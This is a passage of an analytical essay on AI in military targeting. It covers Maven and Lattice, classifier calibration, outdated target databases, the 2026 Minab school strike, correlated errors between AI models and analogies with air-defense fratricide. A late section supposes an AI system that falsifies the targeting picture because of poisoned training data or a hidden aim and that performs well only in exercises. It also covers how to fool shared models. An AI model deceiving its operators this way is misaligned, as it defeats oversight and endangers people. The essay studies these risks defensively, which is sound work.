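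NATO bought its own version in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations. The US Army is buying TITAN, a mobile ground station that gathers data from satellites and other sensors for targeting. Smith (2026) reports in *Palantir, Anduril Win $192M in Army TITAN Production Orders* that Palantir leads production while Anduril, a weapons company, handles the hardware.

Anduril's Lattice software combines data from cameras, radars and other sensors and can direct drones. US Customs and Border Protection uses it with surveillance towers that distinguish people from vehicles and animals. Anduril announced in 2025 that the Army had chosen Lattice for fire control against drones, as part of a branch of the IBCS air-defense network. Anduril says Lattice uses machine learning to detect, classify and track objects. Older air-defense systems such as Patriot and CEC label tracks mostly by written rules.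 The Pentagon has published too little about the command software for Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, to show what machine learning will do in it.

### From an image to a target list

Suppose a satellite photographs a long vehicle under a tarpaulin beside a warehouse. A computer-vision model marks the vehicle and computes a raw score *z* for each class of object it has learned. A common formula then converts the scores into figures that add up to one:

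$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the scores are 3 for "missile launcher", 1 for "cargo truck" and 0 for "bus", the formula gives 84%, 11% and 4%. Apart from rounding, these figures add up to 100% even if the vehicle is a crane and the model was never trained to recognize cranes. The 84% is a true probability only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 84 of every 100 objects given 84% for "missile launcher" are launchers. A model that is well calibrated on its test images can be badly calibrated on images from a different sensor or season.

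The software or an analyst then turns the score into a label. With a cutoff of 80%, the vehicle is labeled a "missile launcher", just like one that scored 99%. The screen can display the score beside the label, but a briefing slide or a message to another unit may include only the label.

Next, the software or an analyst compares the detection with older records. For fixed sites, the US military's main source is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), in which each potential target has what the military calls a basic encyclopedia entry. If the database lists the warehouse as a missile depot, the vehicle beside it looks more like a launcher. This inference is reasonable if the entry is correct, but an old mistake in the entry would also make the new detection look more certain.

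The label for a building often comes from the database alone, without any classifier, and it can become wrong without anyone making a new mistake. Suppose one in every 500 military buildings passes to civilian use each year. The share of entries that are out of date after ten years is

$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{10} \approx 2\%$$

On a list of 1,000 such buildings, about 20 would be civilian, although every entry was correct when it was written. A user could notice this risk by looking at the date of the last check, but only if that date stays with the label.

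A language model may then summarize the reports about the site. If several of the reports took their description from the same database entry, a reader of the summary may count that entry as several independent sources. The model can also leave out the age of the imagery.

The site next goes on a target list, and people have to approve it. Albergotti describes the process for deliberate targets, which planners choose in advance. US Central Command (CENTCOM) keeps a list compiled over decades, and military lawyers examine it. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers check the targets again. If they notice something odd, they can request a computer comparison of satellite images from different dates. A reviewer whose information is out of date would have little reason to request a comparison.

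According to Harper, the Pentagon's AI chief credits Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. Many teams work in parallel and planners had prepared some targets years before, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on a single target. It also doesn't show how many targets were labeled correctly.

The number of people who see a label is not public either. Maven's 100,000 users presumably do not all see every target, since access depends on their clearance and work. But an error in a shared database can reach every team that uses it.

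### How accurate are the classifiers?

The Pentagon has not published error rates for Maven's current models, and the few public figures are old. In 2024 Bloomberg reported numbers from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, an early user of Maven. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's accuracy was about 60%, and less than 30% in snow. The report did not give the number of images or their difficulty.

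An Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described a larger gap in 2021. An experimental model had learned to find one type of missile in images taken by one sensor at a slanting angle. When the Air Force tested it on a different sensor's images of several missiles, taken from almost straight overhead, it was right about 25% of the time, but its own estimate of its accuracy was about 90%.

Today's models are probably much better at both tasks, because computer vision has improved greatly since then. Simpson's example still shows that good results under one set of conditions may not carry over to another. The tank figures also show only how often Maven recognized a tank, not how often it labelled something else as one, which is the error that matters most for mistaken strikes. A commander would need both rates for the terrain, weather and sensors actually in use.

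### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, near the Strait of Hormuz. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168, according to AP (2026). Iranian state media report that 168 children and 14 adults died.

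The school building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base in a single compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from December 2025 shows people apparently playing in the schoolyard, according to 袁 (2026), *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a summary of CNN's reporting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The school also had a website.

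The US target records did not reflect the change. CENTCOM created the coordinates for the strike from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the target list described the building as a factory.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least one American analyst noticed the building was a school and recorded the change in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool was not connected to the official target database, where people had to enter changes by hand. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. A US official gave AP a similar account and said the people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school.

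The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds, also from CNN's sources, that a separate surveillance tool detected the changes at the site. This finding did not reach the database either. It may be the analyst's 2019 note described differently, so the two reports don't establish that the military missed two chances.

MIDB and its intended successor, MARS, did carry a more general warning that the information on Iranian targets needed an update before use. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprint of a New York Times report, explains that intelligence officers normally check old entries against recent imagery. But according to two sources in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior commanders bypassed the warnings for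 "expediency". Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, and analysts updated the most urgent ones first, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority entries, including the one for the school, were still out of date when the war began.

Checking the target against a no-strike list of protected sites might have revealed the error, but that list was out of date too. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had stopped the office's work on updating no-strike lists. Even without the cuts, the office might not have found this school in time. Bryant said the lists were already known to be outdated when he worked there, and he joined in 2024, before Hegseth took over.

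### What the Pentagon has disclosed

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although within two weeks a preliminary assessment found it at fault. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that the full investigation would include interviews with everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike. The general in charge submitted a first version of the report in April, according to members of Congress, and CENTCOM kept it for further review.

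Cohen's sources complained that CENTCOM had never requested the last stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the intelligence about a strike. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that stage. The official also attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of the targeting process.

Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) that lawmakers demanded the findings in July. In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold them until after the midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that they were still unpublished on 26 November, after the elections. The account of the outdated entry and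 the bypassed warnings therefore comes mostly from anonymous officials, though the satellite images support part of it.

### What role did AI play?

No public evidence shows that an AI system labelled the school a military target. The mistaken entry probably dates from when the building was part of the base. The school had separated from the base by 2016, a year before Project Maven began. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that human error was more likely. Albergotti's sources agreed. But Newsweek reported in November that officials' explanations for the strike included over-reliance on AI.

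These explanations are compatible if people created the wrong label and others later trusted software that displayed it. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran. Air Force Times reports that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target.

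| Question | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Who created the wrong label? | Probably people, years before the strike |
| Was Maven used in the campaign? | Yes |
| Did Maven suggest the school or rank it as a target? | Not known |
| Did a language model summarize information about the site? | Not known |
| Did computer vision compare old and new images before the strike? | Not known |
| Did software flag the data as outdated? | Yes, according to CNN's sources |
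| Who decided to go ahead despite the warnings? | Senior commanders, according to CNN's sources |

Sources also disagree about what Claude did in the campaign. The Decoder writes that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times reports that it does not directly create targets but helps Maven and other software identify "points of interest". They may differ partly in wording, since an officer can turn a point of interest into a target. Neither account establishes that the school was among these targets or points of interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike.

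Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Even if that is correct, Maven could still have contributed. A program that accurately displays a wrong database entry is working as designed, but it can help people act on the entry faster than they can check it.

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. This is plausible for detection, since a model that compared the 2013 and 2016 images might well have noticed the fence. But Albergotti was writing in March, before reports that an analyst had noticed the change and that the databases had contained warnings. Another detection would have helped only if it had corrected the target entry or made someone stop the strike.

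CENTCOM has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Automatic checks could find many outdated entries that analysts have no time to review. Commanders in a hurry bypassed the earlier warnings, so these checks would be a much stronger safeguard if a failed check kept a target off the strike list until someone had examined recent imagery.

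## What do the air-defense cases predict for AI-fused targeting pictures?

The air-defense cases suggest that an AI-fused targeting picture will probably contain fewer wrong labels than the separate pictures it replaces, but that people will have more trouble catching those that remain. This prediction is more likely to hold for decisions crews make in seconds than for strikes planners prepare over days. It also covers only honest mistakes, because nobody had falsified the picture in any of the past cases.

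### The argument from air defense

Comparisons between AI targeting and systems such as Patriot usually rest on four premises:

- One source supplies labels to many users.
- Users see the labels but not the evidence for them.
- Whoever checks a label relies on the same source.
- Nobody has time to look elsewhere.

If all four are true, one wrong label will reach many users, the checks will confirm it, and someone will act on it before contrary evidence turns up. That is roughly what happened to the Navy F/A-18 in 2003, when two Patriot batteries and their command post all showed a missile that did not exist. This pattern fits the Vincennes case poorly, because the correct altitude was available on the crew's own consoles.

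Current AI systems share labels widely. Maven has more than 100,000 users, and Britain is spending £19.7 million on Project Nexus, which combines sensor data from NATO partners for air operations, according to *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). In that article, the defense analyst Branko Ruzic argues that the 2003 fault lay in one Patriot battery's identification system, whereas today every unit running the same AI model would repeat such a fault. This understates how much the batteries already had in common, since Patriot software mislabelled friendly jets at more than one of them. AI would extend this existing problem to more users and more kinds of target.

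The system's design determines whether users see the evidence behind a label. Link 16 sends a finished identity, but newer software can attach an image, the date of the last check and the original reports to each label. Ruzic writes that, in practice, military displays often show a single confidence score and a recommended action. A score is a poor substitute for evidence. In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune found that image classifiers could label patterns resembling static as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence (recounted in Scharre 2016, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*).

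The cases differ most in how much time people have. A crew facing a missile has seconds, while reviewers of a planned strike have a day or two. But extra time helps only if people use it to get new evidence. The F-15 pilots who shot down two Black Hawks in 1994 had no need to hurry, and repeated reviews did not prevent the strike on the school in Minab.

Outsiders will find it harder to tell how independent the checks are. An analyst can look at fresh images, as one apparently did for the school in 2019. But a force that strikes hundreds of targets a day will be tempted to have a second AI model do the checking.

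### Twenty units and one label

Suppose 20 units are watching a friendly aircraft, and each has a 1% chance of labelling it hostile. If each unit uses its own sensors and software and errs independently, an average of 0.2 units will be wrong. If all 20 take their label from one shared system with the same 1% error rate, the average is still 0.2, but whenever the system is wrong, all 20 units are wrong at once. If fusing more data cuts the shared error rate to 0.2%, the average falls to 0.04, but each error still affects all 20 units.

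| | Average number of wrong units | Chance that at least one is wrong | Chance that all 20 are wrong | Chance that a wrong label survives a check with another unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate systems, 1% error rate | 0.2 | 18% | Practically zero | 0.2% |
| One shared system, 1% error rate | 0.2 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One fused system, 0.2% error rate | 0.04 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

If units don't consult one another, an aircraft's crew is much safer with a shared picture, because a single missile can destroy the aircraft. With separate systems, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the 20 units will mistake the aircraft for an enemy. Separate systems are as safe for the crew as the fused one only if each unit asks another before firing, as in the last column.

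Asking another unit to confirm a label adds no evidence when both units have the same fused picture. A check that used other evidence and wrongly approved only 1% of the false labels would cut the fused system's risk from 0.2% to 0.002%. On these numbers, fusing the data and keeping a separate check is better than returning to 20 separate pictures.

A low average error rate can hide a type of aircraft that the fused system always misidentifies. If a new type of allied drone makes up 0.2% of the traffic and the system always labels it hostile, those errors add only 0.2 percentage points to the average error rate, but every unit will be ready to shoot down every one of those drones.

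### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

A second AI model is a useful check only if it is often right when the first is wrong. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) separates each model's error rate from the chance that all the models fail together, and notes that running the same algorithm again on the same data does little to reduce that chance.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more answer choices, the figures were 42% and 13%. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even if different companies had made them. These rates don't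 translate directly to a choice between "friend" and "hostile". Two models that are both wrong must then agree, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong on the same case.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this. They had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better, and the models were right about 92% of the time. They erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.56. If two models have the same error rate *p* and their errors have a correlation *ρ*, then

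$$P(\text{second wrong} \mid \text{first wrong}) = p + \rho(1-p)$$

With an error rate of 8%, this gives about 60%. A user who assumed that the models were independent would expect 8%.

Adding more models of similar ability doesn't help much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine models contained about as much independent information as two, and that judges beyond the fifth added almost nothing. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Less similar models can help more. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller open models to six leading ones, the panel's independent information rose from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8, but the majority vote improved only from 90.0% to 91.5% because the smaller models were less accurate.

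A majority vote can discard a correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, the best single model on 90.5%, and a majority vote on only 84.3%. Similarly, somebody in USS Gettysburg's strike group had the correct label in 2024, but it did not prevail. A targeting system that shows users which sources disagree may therefore be safer than one that shows only the majority's answer.

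These experiments used text, but much of a targeting picture comes from images. *HiBug2* (2025) compared the kinds of image on which object detectors did worst. The worst tenth of these kinds overlapped by 86% on average among four detectors, compared with about 10% expected from random selections. For three models that classified whole images, the overlap was 31%.

*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested leading general-purpose models on crowded scenes such as aerial photographs and store shelves. GPT-6.1 found the most objects, and the other two models each found between 0.7% and 9% of the objects it missed three times in a row. A different model was much better at flagging wrong answers. When the task was to click on a particular item on a computer screen, it disagreed with 14 of GPT-6.1's 23 wrong clicks, while a second attempt by GPT-6.1 disagreed with only four. This suggests that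 in targeting, a second model may help expose an object wrongly identified as a missile launcher but will seldom find an ambulance that the first model missed.

Sometimes no model can get the answer from the data. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten very different models to classify land cover in an airborne image that recorded 204 wavelengths of light. All ten misclassified the same 1,156 of about 39,000 pixels. Even if each model had been wrong 30% of the time, independent errors would have produced less than one such pixel on average. The team attributes the errors to two kinds of land cover that look alike at those wavelengths. An eleventh model would probably misclassify those pixels too, but a site visit could show which kind of land cover is there.

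A second model can still be worth having. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which five AI-written versions of a program voted on each result. Voting improved the results, but by less than half as much as it would have if the versions' errors had been independent. No public figures show whether Maven's models err together, so it is unclear how far these results apply to military systems.

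### How AI differs from Patriot and Aegis

In some ways the comparison with older systems underrates AI. Patriot relied largely on flight paths, whereas a fused system can also use flight plans, the locations of friendly units and earlier detections by other radars. Any of these might have helped identify the Tornado. The system can also send a probability with a list of the reports it is based on, so that the receiver doesn't count one report twice.

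AI could also help when people misreport correct data. Aboard Vincennes, following the computer's data might have prevented the shootdown. A program that compared the crew's spoken reports with the recorded altitudes could have warned Captain Rogers that the aircraft was climbing.

AI is also riskier because its mistakes are harder to explain. The British board that investigated the Tornado's loss could examine Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles and conclude that they were too broad. A neural network has no such list of criteria, so investigators would have to test it on many altered inputs to work out why it chose a label, and they might never be sure.

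A fault in shared software can also disable every unit at once, leaving none able to help the others. Scharre describes how eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. All eight had the same software fault, which testing had not revealed.

Updates can introduce such faults everywhere at once. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and changed their driver-assistance software over the air. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), note that drivers got a written summary, which they could ignore, and no training. A targeting system could change overnight in the same way, while its users kept the habits they had learned on the old version. If each monthly update had a 2% chance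 of adding a serious labelling fault, the chance of at least one such fault in a year would be

$$1 - 0.98^{12} \approx 22\%$$

A force could reduce the risk by updating a few units first and comparing their labels for a few weeks with those of units still running the old version. This comparison would be a partial check on the new software.

### Deliberate deception

An enemy may try to fool the AI model that a whole force uses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes experiments in which inputs altered to fool one model also fooled others, to the extent that the models shared structure. A paint scheme that caused one unit's software to classify missile launchers as buses would work against every unit with that software, and perhaps against a second model meant to check the first.

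An intruder in the system could falsify the picture directly, and the air-defense cases are a poor guide to that danger. Nobody in those cases was trying to hide the truth, so correct data often survived somewhere. An intruder could alter the supporting records along with the label and act when few people were likely to check. Crews have believed accidental false labels, so they would probably believe a plausible deliberate one. The cases provide no basis for estimating how often someone would plant a false label or how often a crew would notice it.

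Methods that find accidental errors may also fail to find deliberate tampering. Suppose inspectors check 300 randomly chosen labels out of 10,000. They have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error if 1% of the labels are wrong, but only a 3% chance of finding a single label changed by an intruder.

The AI system could itself falsify the picture, for example because an attacker had tampered with its training data or training had given it an aim its developers did not intend. Its explanation of a label would then be no more trustworthy than the label. It might also perform well in every test if it could tell exercises from real operations.

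*From Seeing to Reporting* proves that if a model's outputs would be the same whether its report was right or wrong, no rule based only on those outputs can distinguish the two cases. Users of an AI-fused targeting picture would therefore need evidence that the AI cannot change, such as the original sensor recordings stored on a separate system. Ruzic recommends logs of sensor and model inputs that nobody can alter afterward. These would mainly help investigators, unless someone also checked them before an attack.

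### What analysts conclude from the same cases

Scharre warned in 2016 that a software flaw repeated across autonomous weapons could cause "mass fratricide". He argued that requiring a person to approve each attack is a natural fail-safe, because that person can stop after the first mistake. He was writing about weapons that choose their own targets. In systems such as Maven, people approve the targets, but if many of them rely on the same wrong picture, they may make many mistakes before anyone discovers the first one.

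Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army's rules and training biased Patriot crews toward trusting the system, while the Navy's biased Aegis crews toward human judgment, and that both approaches led to disaster. They conclude that keeping a person involved cannot prevent every accident, and that each organization has to match its training and procedures to what its technology can do.

The brief says that Aegis identified the airliner as civilian in 1988. This overstates what happened, because the computer held a civil code but the crew had labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy". The brief's contrast between the services also became less clear a month after publication, when Gettysburg's crew trusted failing IFF equipment. There is a hint of this problem in the brief itself, which quotes a 1991 Navy training manual saying that crews must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and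 they cannot get the correct IFF response.

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air-defense systems and argued that decades of automation had left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They set three conditions for meaningful control:

- Operators understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses.
- They know enough about the surrounding situation.
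- They are able to question the system's decisions.

Gettysburg's crew did not meet the first two, since the new shift did not know that its IFF was failing or that friendly jets were still in the air. Bode and Watts also cite Flight 752 in support of their argument, but it fits less well because a radar misaligned by more than 100 degrees would have misled even a crew with no automation.

Bode and Watts want states to write their conditions into international law. The policy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (ARI, 2026) focuses more on developers. It treats brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to attack as design problems that operators cannot solve, and proposes that the Pentagon certify systems before it awards contracts. Certification would help with the system as first delivered, but a later update could make the certificate obsolete.

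Other analysts start from how often people misidentify targets without AI. CNA reported in 2018 that fratricide accounted for 17% of US casualties in the major combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war. It also described troops who mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. It proposed moving some decisions to earlier stages of targeting, when people are under less pressure. This is sensible for many decisions, but an early decision can go out of date, as the one about the building in the Minab strike did.

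CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* gives a low rating to the real risk of friendly fire and civilian casualties from commonly voiced concerns about AI, partly because militaries use weapons within a larger process of planning and review. The Minab strike weakens the argument that this process will catch a wrong label, but it does not refute the rating, since no public evidence shows that AI caused the error.

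Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, ask how AI could protect civilians, a question they think the debate has neglected. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that human involvement sometimes makes a system work less well, for instance when a ship has to defend itself faster than a person can react. This is a good argument for automatic defense against a missile that is already close, but it doesn't help establish that the approaching object is a missile. In 2003 and 2024, crews mistook friendly aircraft for missiles.

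Analysts who emphasize human mistakes argue that AI will reduce the total number of wrong labels, while critics argue that the usual checks will catch a smaller share of those that remain. Both arguments are strong and could both be right, but neither side has published the measurements that would show which effect is larger.

Some comparisons with AI have also come too early. Days after three F-15s went down over Kuwait, New Lines Magazine ran a warning about AI based on the loss, but there is no published account of an AI system supplying the label.

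### Predictions that could fail

Exercises and future investigations could test the analogy. The thresholds in the table are judgments, and results between the last two columns would be inconclusive.

| Test | Expected if the analogy holds | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Testers plant 100 wrong labels in the picture that all units share and 100 in one unit's copy only | Crews stop fewer than half as many mistaken launches when the error is shared | Crews stop at least 80% as many |
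| Two companies' models label the same 10,000 images of friendly and civilian objects | When one model wrongly says "hostile", the other does so at least three times as often as its average | The other does so less than 1.5 times as often |
| Reviewers check wrong labels either with a second model using the same images or with a different type of sensor | The new sensor exposes at least 1.5 times as many errors | The second model exposes as many errors or more |
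| Crews get ten minutes instead of one to check a shared display, with no new evidence | They catch less than 10 percentage points more of the wrong labels | They catch at least 25 points more |
| A force measures its labels in similar exercises before and after it fuses its pictures | Wrong labels fall by at least a quarter, but most units now share a larger proportion of them | Wrong labels do not fall, or units share no more of them than before |
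| Investigators publish reports on the next five mistaken attacks in which an AI-fused picture showed the wrong label | In at least three, someone in the force had the correct information before the attack | In at least three, nobody did |

The threshold for the two companies' models is well below the factor of 7.7 that Hossain and colleagues found, because image models may err more independently than language models do. If the prediction about the two companies' models is wrong, a second model would be a much better safeguard than existing measurements suggest. If the prediction about extra time is wrong, the analogy would be weak for planned strikes.

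Testing the prediction about future attacks depends on what governments publish. The US F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz in December 2026 could be an early case, but only if the investigation finds that an AI-fused picture showed the wrong label. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an unnamed official confirmed that American forces fired on the jet. The Pentagon also announced that it will call such events "Incorrect Targeting" instead of "friendly fire", so anyone counting future cases will have to search for both terms.
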